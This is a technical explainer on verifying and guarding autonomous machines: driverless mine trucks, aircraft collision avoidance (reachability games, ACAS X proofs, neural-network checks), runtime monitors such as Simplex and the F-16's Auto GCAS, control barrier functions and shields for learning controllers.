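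The mine then equipped the excavator with a system that gives an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres and stops the dozer at 20 metres. Anyone who enters the area must also carry a device that can stop all dozers within 400 metres. The machines now check what the mine had previously assumed about where people would work. The mine no longer needs the earth banks, but it now depends on electronics, which can fail, as when a damaged sensor disabled the excavator's earlier positioning device. Staff must therefore confirm that the new systems work before operations begin.

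*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a manned water cart. The control room had sent the truck through a right turn that was in its digital map, but the junction wasn't marked on the ground. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 km/h, couldn't avoid it. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

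A truck that followed the passive safety rule for ground robots would have to slow down for every oncoming vehicle in case it swerved. To avoid this, a mine operator can assume that drivers will stay out of a truck's path, but then drivers need to know where that path is. The water cart had a display for this purpose, but its driver was still not fully aware of the truck's route.

In March 2019, an unloaded driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine slid into the path of a loaded one in wet weather, according to the regulator's statement in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. The trade publication Fully Loaded reported that BHP had not applied its speed restrictions because the rain came so suddenly. If rain halves the braking rate, a truck has to drive about 30 per cent slower to keep the same braking distance. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile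 autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) had already listed lower speeds and a halt in bad weather among the possible measures. Such measures have to take effect before the road becomes slippery.

*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), also from Western Australia's mining regulator, DMIRS, describes a near miss after a communications trailer failed. Two driverless trucks stopped, and two workers went to drive them away manually. Everyone believed the trucks had lost contact with the control system. In fact, the trucks were still switched on and waiting, because other vehicles nearby had lost contact and the system kept a safety bubble around those vehicles.

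Colleagues deactivated the last of those vehicles as the workers were about to climb aboard. The bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off. One worker got into the cab and took control while the other moved out of the way.

Modelled as a hybrid automaton, the trucks were in a mode whose exit guard had just become true, while the workers thought the trucks were in a mode with no automatic exit. The trucks' status lights showed the difference, but the workers did not observe them. In the tunnel design, human operators restart the machines after an emergency stop. A similar rule would have kept these trucks still if the mine had also applied it to stops caused by other vehicles.

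Human supervisors cannot reliably correct such failures. In Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024), doctoral researcher Marea de Koning warns that people supervising automated machines can become bored or confused, or trust the automation too much. She concludes that the machine must be able to manage its own behaviour safely.

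### What the law and standards require

In the European Union, Directive 2006/42/EC governs machinery until Regulation 2023/1230 replaces it in January 2027. Both require manufacturers to assess and reduce risks, and both let them demonstrate compliance by following harmonised standards. For mobile machines that drive themselves, the new regulation calls for either an enclosed, protected zone or sensors that detect people and obstacles, or both.

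ISO 17757 adds requirements for the operating zone, access control and supervision of autonomous mining machines. For factory robots, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 sets out functional safety requirements in more detail and includes rules for robots that work alongside people.

None of these documents requires a formal proof. They rely mainly on risk assessment, testing and functional safety, which concerns how dependably a safety function works. Under a related standard, EN ISO 13849-1, designers give each safety function a performance level, which affects how much redundancy and testing the function needs. Such an assessment can show that the stop circuit on a dozer is very unlikely to fail. A proof about a hybrid model could answer the separate question of whether the dozer can stop within 20 metres if the circuit works.

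Australian regulators take a similar approach. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code recommends hazard studies and functional safety analysis, and allows other methods that achieve an equivalent standard. In New South Wales, operators must manage risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Before the accident at Wilpinjong, the mine's risk assessment had listed collision avoidance as a possible measure, but the mine judged it not reasonably practicable. The regulator's preliminary investigation found no material breach of the law.

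## Aircraft that must keep apart

Most of the machines described so far can make themselves safe by stopping. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it has to turn, climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, whose pilot may also be manoeuvring.

Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000) treated such an encounter as a game in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*. They had in mind "free flight", a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes and use software to find and resolve conflicts.

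### Two aircraft as one moving point

Each aircraft has a protected zone with a radius of 2.5 nautical miles, so two aircraft at the same altitude lose separation when they come within 5 nautical miles of each other. Describing both aircraft takes six variables: two position coordinates and a heading for each. Because only their relative position and heading matter, we can place aircraft 1 at the origin, facing along the x-axis, and use just three variables: the position (x, y) of aircraft 2 and the difference ψ between the headings.

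```
x′ = −v₁ + v₂ cos ψ + ω₁y
y′ = v₂ sin ψ − ω₁x
ψ′ = ω₂ − ω₁
```

Here v is an aircraft's speed and ω its turning rate. When aircraft 1 flies forwards, aircraft 2 appears to move backwards, which gives the term −v₁. The terms with ω₁ appear because the coordinates rotate with aircraft 1 when it turns. The forbidden region is the disc x² + y² < 25.

Aircraft 1 is the controller and aircraft 2 is the environment. The guarantee has to hold for anything the pilot of aircraft 2 does within his limits, even though he is not really hostile. The task is to find every state from which aircraft 2 could force a loss of separation. The remaining states form the safe set.

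### The Hamilton–Jacobi equation

The cart's safe set came from removing bad states round by round. With continuous motion, the edge of the bad region moves smoothly, and a differential equation describes its movement.

The calculation starts with a function l that is negative inside the forbidden region, such as x² + y² − 25. Time t runs backwards from zero. For a state z, the value J(z, t) is the final value of l if the aircraft start in z at time t, play the game as well as they can, and stop at time zero. A negative J means that aircraft 2 can force a loss of separation within that time. J satisfies

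```
−∂J/∂t = H(z, ∂J/∂z)            where J > 0
−∂J/∂t = min{0, H(z, ∂J/∂z)}    where J ≤ 0
J(z, 0) = l(z)

H(z, p) = max over u, min over d, of p · f(z, u, d)
```

- f stands for the equations of motion, u for the controller's command and d for the other aircraft's.
- p is the slope of J in each direction, so p · f is the rate at which J changes as the aircraft move.
- The controller picks u to make this rate as high as possible. The other aircraft then picks d, already knowing u, to make it as low as possible. This order gives the opponent the advantage, which keeps the result on the safe side.
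- The left-hand side is the change in J as the starting time moves further back.
- The minimum with zero keeps a lost state lost.

An invented example with one variable can be solved by hand. One aircraft follows another along the same route, and the gap z must stay at 5 miles or more, so l(z) = z − 5. The follower can fly at 7 to 8 miles a minute and the leader at 6.5 to 8. The gap changes at the leader's speed minus the follower's. Since J rises with the gap, p is 1. The follower's best choice is 7 and the leader's worst is 6.5, so H = −0.5. The solution is

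J(z, t) = z − 5 + 0.5t

At t = −10, ten minutes before time zero, this expression is z − 10, so a leader with ten minutes can force a loss of separation from any gap below 10 miles. The boundary keeps moving outwards as t goes further back, so no gap is safe indefinitely.

If the follower can slow down to 6 miles a minute, H becomes +0.5. The first line of the equation alone would then give J = 0.5 for a gap of 4 miles three minutes before the end, because the gap could grow to 5.5 miles in that time. But the aircraft had already lost separation at the start. Taking the minimum with zero prevents this mistake, so the unsafe region stays at gaps below 5 miles.

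With two variables, the boundary can move and then stop. For the warehouse cart, it stops at the edge of the safe set, the curve d = v²/2, where H is zero.

Rufus Isaacs worked out games of this type at the Rand Corporation in the early 1950s. Tomlin and colleagues note that he was thinking of dogfights and missiles.

### When to start turning

Tomlin and colleagues added discrete modes and applied the method to an avoidance manoeuvre. Both aircraft cruise until they are within some distance of each other. Each then turns 90 degrees to the right, flies a half circle and resumes its original heading. The unknowns are when to start turning and how wide the half circle must be.

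The algorithm alternates between analyzing the aircraft's motion and the controller's mode switches. In each round it removes the states from which the aircraft can lose separation before the controller can switch to a mode that is still safe. In this example it finished after three rounds.

The result divides the cruising states into several zones. While the aircraft are far apart, the controller must not start the manoeuvre, because they could lose separation during or after the half circle. When they are closer, it may start the manoeuvre at any time, but must do so by the time they reach the edge of the safe set. In another zone, it is already too late for the manoeuvre to keep them apart. A wider half circle shrinks this zone, and above a critical radius the manoeuvre always works if the aircraft detect the conflict early enough.

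To draw the result in two dimensions, Tomlin and colleagues fixed both speeds and the relative heading, and made both aircraft switch at the same instant, which leaves the other pilot no decisions to make. They also consider ranges of possible speeds elsewhere.

### The cost of another variable

These examples were small enough to solve with formulas. For most others, a computer has to approximate J on a grid, and every extra variable multiplies the number of points. With 100 points per variable, two aircraft need a million points (100³) in relative coordinates and a trillion (100⁶) in absolute coordinates. Adding a third aircraft brings the relative model to six variables too. At 8 bytes per point, J would then need 8 terabytes, and the computer would have to update all of it at every time step. A fourth aircraft would multiply the number of points by another million.

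A finer grid also requires more computation. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of grid points by about 8 with three variables and 64 with six.

### A table that gives advice

ACAS X is an industrial collision avoidance system that addresses the same problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration led its development as the successor to TCAS, which large passenger aircraft must carry. TCAS has prevented many collisions, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

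Both systems advise the pilot only on vertical speed, for example "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not descend". They are meant to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the other aircraft.

ACAS X bases its advice on a table of scores. The developers started from a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may climb, descend or turn. They then used optimisation to calculate the expected score of each possible advisory in each state, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. In flight, the system interpolates between table entries and normally chooses the advisory with the highest score.

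This design makes the system acceptable to pilots, who would come to ignore one that constantly interrupted them. But it balances avoiding collisions against avoiding interruptions, and does not guarantee that following the advice is safe. Writing the table as a hybrid program and proving that program safe would not work, since Platzer estimates that it would have about half a trillion cases.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, avoided this by leaving the table out of the proof. They worked out the states in which each advisory is safe and proved in KeYmaera that it is safe there. They then compared these safe regions with what the table advises.

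### How the pilot responds

The proof needs a model of the pilot as well as the aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues assume that the pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds and then accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at no less than a quarter of gravity (g/4). For four advisories that strengthen an earlier one, they assume 3 seconds and g/3. They also allow for the pilot accelerating at up to g/3 in the wrong direction before starting to comply.

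A hypothetical example shows how much the delay matters. Two aircraft fly level at the same altitude and approach each other head-on at 1,000 feet per second. The ownship is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute.

| The pilot's reaction | Time until 100 feet above the intruder | Distance needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs at once | 5.6 s | 6,050 ft |
| Flies level for 5 seconds, then climbs | 10.6 s | 11,050 ft |
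| Accelerates downwards at g/3 for 5 seconds, then climbs | 29.7 s | 30,200 ft |

The last pilot descends more than 300 feet before starting to climb. That aircraft might pass safely below the intruder, but the advisory has to work for every permitted reaction, including those in between.

The safe region follows from the slowest permitted climb. Any other compliant flight path is above it, so the intruder is safe if it stays below that path or to the side. As a formula, every point (rₙ, hₙ) on the path must satisfy

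|r − rₙ| > 500 or h − hₙ < −100

where r is the intruder's horizontal distance and h its height relative to the ownship. Descents work the same way, upside down.

This version suits a proof, but it is slow to check for billions of table entries because it involves every point. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also described the region's border by hand, as a series of parabolas and straight lines, and proved that the two versions are equivalent. In theory a tool could have derived the border version from the first, but with 18 variables it would have taken far too long.

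The model assumes that both aircraft keep a constant horizontal course and speed and that the intruder also keeps its vertical speed. These assumptions reduce any encounter to a head-on one with a narrower danger zone. For example, if the aircraft would pass 300 feet apart horizontally, the 500-foot radius shrinks to 400 feet.

### Counterexamples

ACAS X defines its states by 45 relative altitudes, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 33 values for the previous advisory, 101 distances, 187 relative speeds and 37 angles. These give about 648 billion combinations. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports a check of all of them, which took about 8 days on 480 processor cores. Doubling the resolution of the six numerical variables would make the same check take well over a year.

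A state counts as a counterexample if the table's advisory fails the safety condition and another advisory would have met it. This excludes states in which no advisory can help, such as two aircraft flying head-on that are already too close to manoeuvre.

The comparison confirmed that parts of the table are safe but also found counterexamples. The researchers reported these to the developers, who regarded many of them as false alarms. Early in an encounter, ACAS X tends to issue mild advice such as "do not descend". A pilot who obeys it may fly level indefinitely towards an intruder at the same height, so the advisory is unsafe by itself. In practice, the system would order a climb later, while there was still time.

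Jeannin and colleagues responded with a more tolerant condition, under which an advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. For an advisory to climb, they calculate the lowest and highest flight paths the ownship could follow until the next advisory takes effect. The advisory is safeable if the ownship would stay safe by following the lowest path and then making the strongest climb, or by following the highest path and then making the strongest descent. They then compared the table with this condition too.

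Even a state that fails the second condition may be harmless. The condition requires one follow-up that works for every path the pilot might take, whereas ACAS X can choose a follow-up once the pilot's path is known. Jeannin and colleagues proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety, but not that they are necessary. An engineer should therefore examine each counterexample, which may or may not be a defect.

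Even for the states that pass, the comparison assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. It covers the table's grid points but not the interpolated values between them, and it leaves out corrections that the system makes in flight, for instance near the ground. The version tested was a development version called run 13, so applying the counterexamples or confirmed states to a later version requires a new comparison. The proved regions can be reused because they keep the delay and the acceleration as symbols.

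### An intruder that manoeuvres

The weakest part of these proofs is the assumption that the intruder flies straight. A pilot who sees another aircraft approaching may well maneuver, and may choose the wrong maneuver. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) instead modeled the intruder as a second player in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, using the game logic from the train synthesis work.

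In each round, the system issues an advisory, the ownship's pilot chooses a vertical acceleration, and the intruder then chooses its own, up to a limit c. In some models the intruder can change its vertical speed, and in another it has limited control over the aircraft's horizontal closing speed. The models progress from a single advisory that the pilot follows forever, to advisories that only have to work for a limited time, and then to sequences of advisories.

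An advisory to climb can guarantee separation only if the ownship is more manoeuvrable than the intruder. Suppose the ownship can accelerate upwards at g/4 and both aircraft start in level flight at the same height. If the intruder stays level, the ownship is 100 feet above it after 5 seconds. If the intruder follows it up at g/8, gaining 100 feet takes 7 seconds. If the intruder can also accelerate at g/4, it can match the climb and stay at the ownship's height.

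Cleaveland and colleagues prove that under their conditions the ownship always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision. The earlier proofs covered every pilot who complied with the advisory, but they assumed that the intruder flew straight. The game lets the intruder move much more freely, but the pilot has to find the right response. That response can be weaker if the intruder cooperates.

### Neural networks in place of the table

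Jeannin and colleagues suggested that their method could also work for systems based on machine learning. Researchers soon built such a system for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. They trained 45 neural networks, which together took up less than 3 megabytes, to reproduce the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes.

A computer can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives answers for every state between those entries. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that each unit in these networks either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the solver fixes which units pass their input on, the whole network is a linear formula. The solver searches through these cases and can rule out many at once. It proved some of the tested properties and found counterexamples to others.

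One such property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The property concerns a single piece of advice, so proving it does not establish that the aircraft stay apart during the flight that follows.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) connected the two in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They take a control envelope that someone has already proved safe and turn it into a condition on the network. If the network meets the condition in every state, the proof about the envelope also covers the aircraft with the network on board, for unlimited time. Envelopes contain squares and products, like the parabolas above, but fast network checkers handle only linear conditions. Their method therefore splits the problem into linear pieces and uses exact arithmetic where the approximation isn't good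 enough. For networks that give vertical collision avoidance advice, they proved two scenarios safe, and in others they listed all the regions where the advice was unsafe.

### Newer tools for modes and many agents

Tomlin and colleagues' Hamilton–Jacobi algorithm repeatedly recalculates the unsafe set in every mode, which can take a long time. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) build on their earlier method, which describes motion and switching in a single equation. It covers switches that the controller chooses, such as a change of gait, and switches caused by physical events, such as a landing.

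Their new paper also accounts for the goal, by calculating the states from which a robot can reach a target within a set time without entering a forbidden region, despite any modelled disturbance. The ground robot's proofs dealt with safety and arrival separately, but this calculation covers both and also produces the controller. Borquez and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real four-legged robot. It still needs a value for every combination of mode and continuous state. On a grid, an extra mode adds one more layer of values, while an extra continuous variable multiplies the number of values in every layer.

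*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026), a tool for scenarios with many vehicles, limits the work differently. Engineers write each vehicle's decision rules in Python and supply a map and a model of the sensors. The tool compiles the scenario into a hybrid automaton and verifies it by calculating forwards from the starting states.

The number of mode combinations is normally the obstacle to verifying many vehicles together. In one highway example, a car has three intentions (cruise, switch left or switch right) and four kinds of track, so one car has 12 combinations and seven cars have about 36 million. The reachability tool Verse analyzes only the combinations that the vehicles reach, and it verified a scenario with 7 agents and 37 modes in 90 seconds on an ordinary laptop. On scenarios with many agents, it was about ten times as fast as JuliaReach, another reachability tool, but its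 reachable sets were looser, which makes false alarms more likely.

Verse can do this because its input includes every vehicle's decision rules. It checks what these particular vehicles will do, whereas the aircraft games allow the other pilot any manoeuvre within set limits. In Verse's models, vehicles influence one another only when they change mode. It can therefore model a car that changes lane because of a slower car ahead, but not one that continuously adjusts its speed to the car ahead.

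## Guarding a controller that nobody has verified

The networks that replaced the ACAS Xu table were small enough for a solver to check, but many learned controllers are far larger. A program that steers a robot from camera images also lacks a complete specification to verify it against, because nobody can write down exactly which images it must handle correctly.

Testing can't make up for the missing verification. An error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Established methods for safety-critical software allow failure rates below one in a billion, and the National Academies consider the difference "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". If that means one failure per billion hours, confirming it with 95 per cent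 confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 machines running day and night.

Runtime assurance leaves the controller unverified and guards it during operation. The controller proposes a command, a runtime monitor predicts where that command could lead, and a simple fallback controller takes over before the machine leaves the safe set. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the fallback, which can be short programs. The guarantee still depends on the sensors and the plant model. (Other monitors test whether the plant model itself is right, which is a separate job.)

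### When to switch

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the safety rule for ever. Let T be the time until the fallback could next take effect, which includes the wait for the monitor's next check and the response time of the brakes. The unverified controller may stay in charge only if

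every state that the machine can reach within T, whatever the controller commands, lies in R.

Checking only that the machine is in R now is not enough, because of the delay. Suppose a learned program drives the warehouse cart towards a wall. The cart can speed up or slow down at 1 m/s², the monitor checks every half second, and the fallback brakes fully. R is then the cart's earlier invariant, v² ≤ 2d.

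At 2 m/s and 2.1 metres from the wall, the cart is still in R, because it needs only 2 metres to stop. If the monitor approves this state and the program accelerates, then at the next check the cart is 0.98 metres from the wall, moving at 2.5 m/s, and needs 3.13 metres to stop. At 2 m/s, the monitor therefore has to switch at any distance below 4.25 metres. If the cart keeps accelerating for another 0.2 seconds before the brakes respond, this threshold rises to 5.29 metres.

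The calculation is the same as the ground robot's braking test, with T as the delay. The monitor can be less strict if it receives the proposed command and the controller must follow that command until the next check. If the command is to hold the cart's speed at 2 m/s, the cart needs only 3 metres, the threshold in the original cart program.

The monitor also needs a condition for returning control to the learned program. If it returns control as soon as the cart passes the test, the program may accelerate and force another switch half a second later. Engineers can avoid this repeated switching by requiring some extra distance before control is returned, or by letting the fallback bring the cart to a stop first.

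### The F-16's automatic pull-up

In 2013 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with a runtime guard, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The unverified controller in this case is the human pilot, and the system takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Pilots fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in hard turns, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, attributes roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) gives the same figure for deaths but puts the share of aircraft losses at 26 per cent, without limiting that share to the F-16.

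The system takes the aircraft's position from GPS and compares the terrain around its current and projected position with a digital map. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, an autopilot takes over the instant the predicted trajectory touches the terrain profile, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground.

The prediction has to include the recovery. In an invented example, an aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 250 m/s, losing 125 metres of height every second. If it pulls up at 5 g, gravity cancels about 1 g, which leaves 4 g to bend the flight path upwards. The aircraft loses about 215 metres before it flies level. If it first needs a second to roll upright, the total is about 340 metres. A warning that gave the pilot five seconds to react would have to sound 625 metres higher.

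The Air Force Research Laboratory says that the recovery starts at the last instant. The late start matters because fighter pilots fly low on purpose. A guard that often interrupted them would get in the way of the mission, and they would probably switch it off. Defence Blog says that the pilot can override the recovery.

Maps and GPS positions contain errors, so designers want to add a buffer to the terrain height. But if a pilot pulls out of a dive to cross a ridge with 50 metres to spare, a 60-metre buffer triggers an unnecessary recovery. The buffer therefore has to be smaller than the smallest clearance at which pilots deliberately fly, and the maps and GPS have to be accurate enough for their errors to fit within it.

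By May 2020, the system had saved 10 pilots and 9 F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin statement that Defence Blog reproduces. One of the aircraft presumably had two people on board. The system was then in service on more than 600 US Air Force F-16s. The number of saves is probably higher by now, but the Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), on current upgrades to the system, gives no newer count. Saves are good evidence that the recovery works when it starts, but they don't show how often the system intervened without need or failed to intervene.

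Many F-16s still fly without the ground collision avoidance system. Taiwan's have partly analogue flight controls, and the system needs digital ones. According to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), Taiwan asked for the system after an F-16 flew into a mountain in 2018, and has since lost pilots who blacked out in hard turns. In December 2025 another pilot blacked out, and his aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's radio calls woke him. On 6 January 2026 an F-16V without the system crashed into the sea.

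Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that people should not blame that crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. The system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it can't act if that computer has failed. Any guard that shares a computer, a sensor or a power supply with the controller it monitors has the same weakness.

The ground is a simpler obstacle than another aircraft because it stays where the map shows it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's team built a second system to prevent collisions in the air and combined it with the ground system, as Weber reports. The combined system has to predict collisions with other aircraft as well as with terrain. The simpler ground system is spreading to other aircraft types, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs,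 EA-18s*.

Learned controllers now also fly the experimental X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. In the HAVE HEAT test programme, AI agents used live infrared data to steer it towards an airborne target and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports another test, in which onboard AI evaded a simulated missile. These results concern the agents' skill. Judging a runtime guard would also require knowing how often a monitor or safety pilot had to take over, and how close the aircraft came to its limits before that.

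### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switching guard lets the cart drive at full speed up to a threshold and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function makes smaller corrections earlier. It is a function h like the water-treatment plant's barrier function, but with the sign reversed, so h is zero or positive where the machine should stay. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework, Mathematical Model, and Five-layer Closed-loop Case Study*, give the usual condition on each command:

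h′ + αh ≥ 0

Here h′ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so h never becomes negative and "h ≥ 0" is an invariant.

The simplest case is a cart at distance d from a wall whose speed u the controller can set directly. With h = d, the distance changes at the rate h′ = −u, and the condition becomes

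u ≤ αd

If α is 1 per second and the planner commands 2 m/s, the guard does nothing until the cart is 2 metres from the wall. It then limits the speed to 1 m/s at 1 metre and 0.5 m/s at half a metre. The guard always picks the permitted command closest to the planner's. For the cart, this is the smaller of the planner's speed and the limit. For a robot with many joints, it is the solution of a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

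A real cart's controller commands the acceleration a, not the speed, and a can't go below −b. To follow the rule u ≤ αd from 2 metres at 2 m/s, the cart would have to decelerate at 2 m/s², twice what its brakes can manage.

When the command is a, h = d no longer works. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain a, so the condition places no direct limit on the command. The condition can also accept states from which the cart can't stop before the wall. With α = 4, it accepts a cart that is 1 metre from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, although the cart needs 2 metres to stop.

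The function has to include the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2b)

This is the distance that would remain if the cart braked fully from now on. Its rate of change is −v − va/b, and for a moving cart the condition becomes

a ≤ −b + αbh/v

For a cart at 2 m/s with b = 1 m/s² and α = 1 per second, this gives:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 m | 1 m/s² |
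| 4 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 3 m | 1 m | −0.5 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | −0.5 m | −1.25 m/s² |

The guard starts slowing the cart at 4 metres and requires full braking only at the edge of the safe set. Inside the safe set, full braking always satisfies the condition because it keeps h constant.

A higher α lets the cart drive faster for longer, but delay can then again leave it unable to stop in time. The condition has to hold at every moment, but a computer picks a command and keeps it until the next cycle. With α = 4, the condition allows the cart to keep its speed of 2 m/s at 2.5 metres from the wall. If the next cycle comes half a second later, the cart is 1.5 metres from the wall and needs 2 metres to stop.

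### When no command satisfies the condition

In the last row of the table, the cart would have to brake at 1.25 m/s² but can only brake at 1 m/s². No available command satisfies the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution, and the designer has to decide in advance what the machine does in that case.

One answer is to switch to a fallback, such as full braking. Another is to let the program violate the condition at a high penalty, so that it returns the command that violates it least. Either way, the cart brakes fully and hits the wall at 1 m/s instead of 2. The softened program is convenient because it always returns an answer, but an engineer who sees the solver working may not notice that the guarantee no longer holds.

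A cart that starts in the safe set gets into this state only if something breaks the model's assumptions, such as a wet floor or somebody stepping out from behind a shelf, or if several conditions conflict, as in Masson's example of the car between two others. When conditions conflict, the designer needs a single safe set that satisfies all of them, which is harder to find than a formula for each.

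### An enforcer for adaptive cruise control

In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (June 2026), Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues proposed a guard that is itself a hybrid automaton. It sits between an untrusted controller and the machine, and can suppress a command, delay it, or insert one of its own. Their example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front.

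The safety rule is that the gap must stay above 10 metres. The automaton has five modes, among them an initial mode and modes for accelerating, cruising and decelerating, plus a failure state for when the rule is broken. Conditions on the gap determine which commands each mode allows. For instance, the car may accelerate only while the gap is above 100 metres.

In the test run, the car starts 95 metres behind a car that drives at a constant 50 km/h. Its own speed is 36 km/h, so the gap grows at first. The faulty controller issues one command per second, or lets the last one continue, and without the enforcer the gap eventually falls below 10 metres. With it, the run goes as follows:

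| Time | Gap | Controller | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | 98.9 m | "accelerate" | holds the command back |
| 1.29 s | 100 m | – | releases the command |
| 5.22 s | 100 m | – | inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 s | 79.2 m | "accelerate" | suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | 70 m | – | inserts "decelerate" |

Three of the five actions fall between the controller's one-second ticks. Sarwar and colleagues regard acting between ticks as their main advance, because earlier enforcers that edit commands on the spot could do so only at fixed ticks. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds on average to respond to a command.

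The evidence for safety, though, is limited to one 15-second simulation without sensor noise or real hardware. At the end, the gap is 55.6 metres and the car is only about 1 m/s faster than the one in front. The car is slowing by 1 m/s², so the gap would stop shrinking at about 55 metres. The run shows that the enforcer can edit commands at the right moments in the model, but the gap never comes near the 10-metre limit.

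The thresholds come from a curve for the highest safe speed v at each gap d, where v_f is the speed of the car in front:

v² = v_f² + 2b(d − 10)

This is the train's constraint for slowing to a target speed. It also covers a front car that brakes to a stop, provided that both cars brake at b and the second one reacts at once. Sarwar and colleagues calculate the curve with b = 6 m/s², but elsewhere in the example they limit the car to 3 m/s². At a gap of 50 metres, the curve allows 26 m/s. If the front car then brakes to a stop at 6 m/s², it travels another 16 metres, so the car behind has 66 metres in which to stop. At 3 m/s² it needs 112. The test doesn't reveal this mismatch because the front car drives at a constant speed.

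Sarwar and colleagues also prove that the enforcer works for any "enforceable" rule, meaning one where every permitted state allows some action that leads to another permitted state. As written, this condition concerns only the instant of the switch, and letting the previous command continue counts as an action. A car 11 metres behind a much slower one could therefore meet the condition, although it is certain to break the rule a moment later. The definition doesn't ensure that the modes leave enough braking distance, so the automaton's designer has to build that in.

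The enforcer has to calculate, while the car is moving, which states the model can reach, so Sarwar and colleagues restrict the method to decidable classes of automata. They leave more complicated motion, noisy sensors and tests on real hardware to future work.

### Shields for programs that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement learner tries commands and receives a numerical reward for good results. It has to make mistakes to learn, which is acceptable in a simulation but not in a warehouse. A shield is a guard that keeps the learner from making dangerous mistakes.

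The idea comes from shield synthesis, which Sarwar and colleagues describe as a way to protect hardware without verifying all of it. An algorithm computes the shield from only a few critical rules in the specification, and the shield changes an output only if a violation is imminent. The supervisor of the waterway lock could serve as such a shield almost unchanged. A learner in charge of the lock could try any order of commands to save time, and the supervisor would still block any command to open a gate at the wrong water level.

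Engineers can place a shield before the learner's decision, where it supplies a list of safe commands to choose from, or after the decision, where it replaces any unsafe choice. The second arrangement needs no change to the learner, but it can keep the learner from learning to act safely on its own. A cart rewarded only for speed gains no reward by braking before a wall if the shield always brakes for it. The finished program then depends on the shield in every run, although the designers may have meant it for emergencies. They can deduct some reward for each intervention, but if the penalty is too high, the cart may learn to stay away from walls it needs to approach.

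A shield can also reduce performance because its safe set is smaller than the true one. The cart's monitor had to switch at 4.25 metres when the command could be anything, but at 3 metres when the command was known. A cart that brakes at 4.25 metres stops more than 2 metres short of the wall and has to creep the rest of the way.

### Robots driven by large learned models

The newest robot controllers are large neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. Zhou and colleagues observe that models that combine perception, reasoning and action this way often weaken hard constraints and guarantees. They recommend using learning in the upper layers of the control system and a conventional controller at the bottom to ensure safety.

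Zhou and colleagues demonstrate this only in a simulation of a single joint swinging back and forth for 4 seconds. The top layer extracts the size and period of the swing from one sentence, a learned model predicts the joint's motion, and a barrier condition keeps the angle within 0.9 radians. They report no violations. The typical tracking error was 0.0218 radians, about 14 per cent higher than the 0.0191 radians for an earlier version that used the known equations instead of a learned model.

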